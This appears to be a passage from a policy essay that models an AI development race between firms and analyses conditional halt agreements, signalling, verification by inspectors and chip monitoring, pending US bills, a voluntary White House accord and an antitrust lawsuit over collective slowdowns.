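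The agreement removes the loss V_R − V_S(0) from both thresholds, so it requires no trust. Low trust therefore makes ruin certain only if stopping is unconditional.

Both firms could still fail to sign if each were sure the other wouldn't. But a firm loses nothing by signing, so any chance that the other will sign is reason enough to do so. The agreement mainly helps rational firms that have misjudged each other, and it can't protect a firm from a rival that really is crazy.

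In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause when other leading developers verifiably did so, but this falls short of such an agreement. If every company made the same pledge, they could all keep racing forever without breaking it, because each would be waiting for the others to stop. They would also need a shared trigger for slowing down and some way to check it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would work with others to "help build systems that a credible slowdown or pause would require."

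### Catching a false stop

A rational firm past the ceiling has no reason to cheat, since racing on alone is worth only 1.67 in the main example. But a crazy firm may well sign if it wants its rival out of the race. If every crazy firm signs and nobody catches any of them, the condition is worthless, and a binding promise is again worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 4.7% chance of being rational.

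Suppose instead that the firm discovers the cheating at a rate d, so that discovery takes 1/d on average, and can then start racing again. Until then, its profit shrinks at the rate β under the full hazard. Compared with never having signed, it loses

αV_R/(d + r + λ + β).

Dividing this by the gain from a real joint stop, 1/r − V_R, gives the odds the firm needs. The table gives the corresponding probabilities for the main example and for the earlier variant in which the hazard barely exceeds the gain from progress (λ = 0.51, β = 0.01).

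| Average time to discover cheating | Chance of a rational rival needed, main example | Chance needed when the hazard barely exceeds the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never discovered | 4.7% | 80% |
| 1 year | 2.8% | 61% |
| 1 month | 0.5% | 17% |

Faster detection always helps here, whereas faster news of an unconditional stop can also tempt a firm to keep racing until it has proof. However, the calculation assumes that a firm can restart at full strength, which *Racing to Ruin* rules out. Catching a cheating rival does a firm little good if its own teams have already scattered.

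False alarms would also reduce the agreement's value. If inspectors wrongly report a breach once every ten years on average, and both firms then race forever, it falls from 10 to 5.6. The firms would need a way to investigate an accusation before either resumed racing.

A court or regulator could enforce such an agreement within one country, but none has authority over both the US and China, so each government would keep it only as long as it preferred to. In an assurance game, that may be enough unless a large prize is close.

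An agreement is harder to start when more parties must sign. Suppose six companies must all sign before it takes effect, and each is 80% likely to. A company that signs then has only a 33% chance that the other five do as well. It still loses nothing by signing, but any one crazy company can block the agreement. If the agreement could start without that company, the others would again risk stopping in vain.

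### Signals that a determined rival wouldn't send

A firm could also try to prove that it is rational. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this problem for states that fear each other, first in the article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and later in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). The article's central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are.

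Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model in the laboratory. A benign player would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit it, and a hostile player would rather exploit it.

| | Both cooperate | Exploit a cooperator | Both defect | Be exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign player | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile player | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The players meet twice, and a weight w multiplies the payoffs of the first meeting. When w is small, the first meeting is a trial with little at stake. Let t be the chance that the other player is benign. Cooperating in the trial proves that a player is benign only if benign players are willing to do it and hostile ones are not. The payoffs determine when both conditions hold.

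- **A hostile player** gives up w by cooperating in the trial, whatever the other player does. If this fools a benign opponent, it gains 2 by exploiting that opponent in the second meeting, which is 2t on average. It won't pretend if w is at least 2t.
- **A benign player** gains w by cooperating with another benign player in the trial and loses w against a hostile one. It also gains 2t on average from cooperation in the second meeting. It will take the risk if w(1 − 2t) is at most 2t.

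At t = 30%, the signal works for any w between 0.6 and 1.5. At 10% the range is 0.20 to 0.25, and at 5% it is 0.100 to 0.111. A suitable first step exists however low trust is, as Kydd argued. But as trust falls, the step has to be smaller and the range narrows, so players who distrust each other have to judge the stakes almost exactly.

In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, people reassured each other less well than the theory predicts. Signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd expected, but even the most credible ones left players quite unsure of each other, and benign pairs often still competed. Low initial trust also made cooperation much harder, although in the theory a small enough first step should overcome it.

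### Can a pause be a signal?

If a firm can't resume after stopping, it can't begin with a small step. If it could pause and resume, it would lose much less when its rival didn't reciprocate. In the main example, a firm that pauses for six weeks while its rival keeps racing loses about 0.06, or 5% of what racing is worth. The pause is worthwhile if it creates at least a 0.8% chance of a joint stop when it ends. In the variant where the hazard barely exceeds the gain from progress, that chance would have to be 30%.

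A gesture that requires little sacrifice is also easy to fake. The determined firm from earlier, which puts the hazard at 0.45 and would never stop for good, values racing beside its rival at 3.3 and racing alone at 20. It has so much to gain from getting the rival to stop that it would make the same six-week pause for a 1.2% chance of doing so. A sincere firm's pause is therefore very weak evidence of sincerity, because a determined firm would usually find it worth copying.

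Anthropic took some steps of this kind in November 2026. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next model, moved more than 100 staff to safety work and asked Congress for rules. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise suggests that investors did not think the company had made a great sacrifice.

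A better signal would be to give up something that matters mainly to a firm that intends to race. Yoder and Haynes mention states that cut military investment or join institutions that constrain them. The equivalent for an AI company might be to let an outside body halt its development if its rivals halt theirs. A rational firm past the ceiling would lose almost nothing, because it would want to stop in that situation anyway, while a crazy firm would give up the one thing it cares about. Promises do little here because both kinds of firm can make them equally easily.

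### What inspectors could see

Verification can provide evidence of whether a rival has stopped, how capable its technology is, and what it intends. A conditional agreement mostly needs evidence that the rival has stopped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of checks on large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are meant to make up for each other's weaknesses.

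Many of the ideal technical methods for verifying AI agreements don't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access, such as in-person inspections of data centres, can often take their place. Companies could also host outside evaluators permanently. Amodei calls this the key step for making any commitment to slow down verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. His version covers the training process as well as finished models. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

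The table gives rough estimates based on how each method works.

| Method | Does it reveal a stop? | Does it reveal capabilities? | Does it reveal intentions? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Yes, at the sites visited | Little | No | Months, depending on how often inspectors visit |
| Chip features and monitoring devices | Yes, for the chips they cover | Only roughly, from the amount of computing | No | Hours or days |
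| Evaluators inside a company | Yes | Yes | Partly, from its plans and discussions | Days or weeks |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, even at secret sites | Sometimes | Sometimes | Unpredictable |

An idle data centre shows only that work has stopped at that site. To show that a whole country has stopped, inspectors also have to rule out hidden sites, and monitoring declared chips doesn't reveal undeclared ones. Progress that needs little computing is even harder to detect, because a researcher with a better training method could advance the state of the art without using enough chips to attract attention.

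Whistleblowers and resident evaluators are slower than chip monitors, but they are the most likely to discover a hidden project or a plan to restart. More intrusive methods may be harder to agree on, because an inspector who can see whether a model is in training may learn how to train one.

### Taking the choice away

A regulator that can halt any developer doesn't need to know who is crazy. If it stops both firms at once, each gets 1/r whatever the other would have chosen, so its payoff doesn't depend on p. Such a regulator is most valuable when firms trust each other least. At p = 5%, a firm in the main example could expect 10 under the regulator, compared with 1.62 from a conditional agreement that crazy firms refuse to sign.

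There is demand for a measure that would work without trust. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that a slowdown was impossible even leaving China aside, because "Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk's support in September for a slower pace might not persuade someone who believes this, but an order to halt wouldn't require his goodwill.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology, so it matters whether a bill covers development or only release.

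- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company that never stopped developing could still advance the frontier in private.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and have them test models even before internal use. It would let the government's AI standards centre limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit the resources that go into developing models.

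The SAFE AI Act comes closest to removing a crazy firm's choice. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. At the main example's hazard rate of 1 a year, the chance of disaster within 18 months is 78%. The real hazard may be far lower, but Hashim and colleagues also consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. The bill has one Republican backer so far.

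Amodei proposes a legal speed limit that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A wait slows the frontier but does not stop it, so in *Racing to Ruin* it would only postpone disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where safety research keeps advancing, a law that kept everyone from moving faster than that research would eliminate the danger. The value of a speed limit therefore depends on whether researchers can use the extra time to make the technology safer.

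### What companies have agreed to so far

The White House accord is much weaker than any of the bills. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

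The auditors' job is to monitor the safety of models. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These measures might reduce the hazard, but they wouldn't show one company whether another had stopped. The accord could still help later, because companies that already have auditors could ask them to verify a halt.

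A stronger agreement between companies may be illegal. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers argue that the companies broke antitrust law by publicly agreeing to slow down, and that customers would get less for their money as a result. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," but not to a company slowing down by itself.

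If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies may not sign a conditional agreement, the safest kind of restraint, which would make sense at any level of trust. A company could still stop first, but that is the riskiest kind and makes sense only if it trusts its rivals enough. Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay, writing that the government should mediate talks about such agreements "or at least enable" them. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), so a government order looks like the safer legal route.

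The plaintiffs have a point that the race model leaves out. The model counts only the firms' profits, so it ignores that when two firms stop together, they keep their profits forever while their customers get no better products. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Karpf thinks regulation should change the industry's incentives but doubts the industry should police itself. A public regulator addresses Karpf's doubt better than a private agreement would, though the leading companies may still shape its rules.

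### Rivals beyond the regulator's reach

An American regulator can't halt a Chinese developer. If a foreign rival is level with the American firms and never stops, a permanent American halt would be in vain. In the main example, that halt would lower the value of an American firm from 1.18 to 0.74.

This changes when one side has a lead and the danger lies only in going beyond the furthest point anyone has reached, as with the hidden tripwire. If the leader stops, there is no danger until the follower catches up. With the main example's numbers, a leader more than about eight months ahead does better to stop for good than to keep racing, even if the follower never stops. A leader that can restart gains from pausing until the follower catches up, however small its lead. The fear of falling behind is therefore a good reason not to quit the race for good with a small lead, but a poor reason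 not to use that lead to work on safety.

Amodei's worry that authoritarian states might win the race is a different objection, because the model has no term for who wins. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster will want to keep the lead, even if giving it up would make everyone safer for a while.

A government could use force against a foreign developer that no regulator can reach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites proposals to sustain cooperation between the US and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. A successful attack would stop even a crazy rival. But a government that wrongly thought its rival was crazy could attack a country that would have been willing to stop. The rival, expecting this, would have a reason to strike first.
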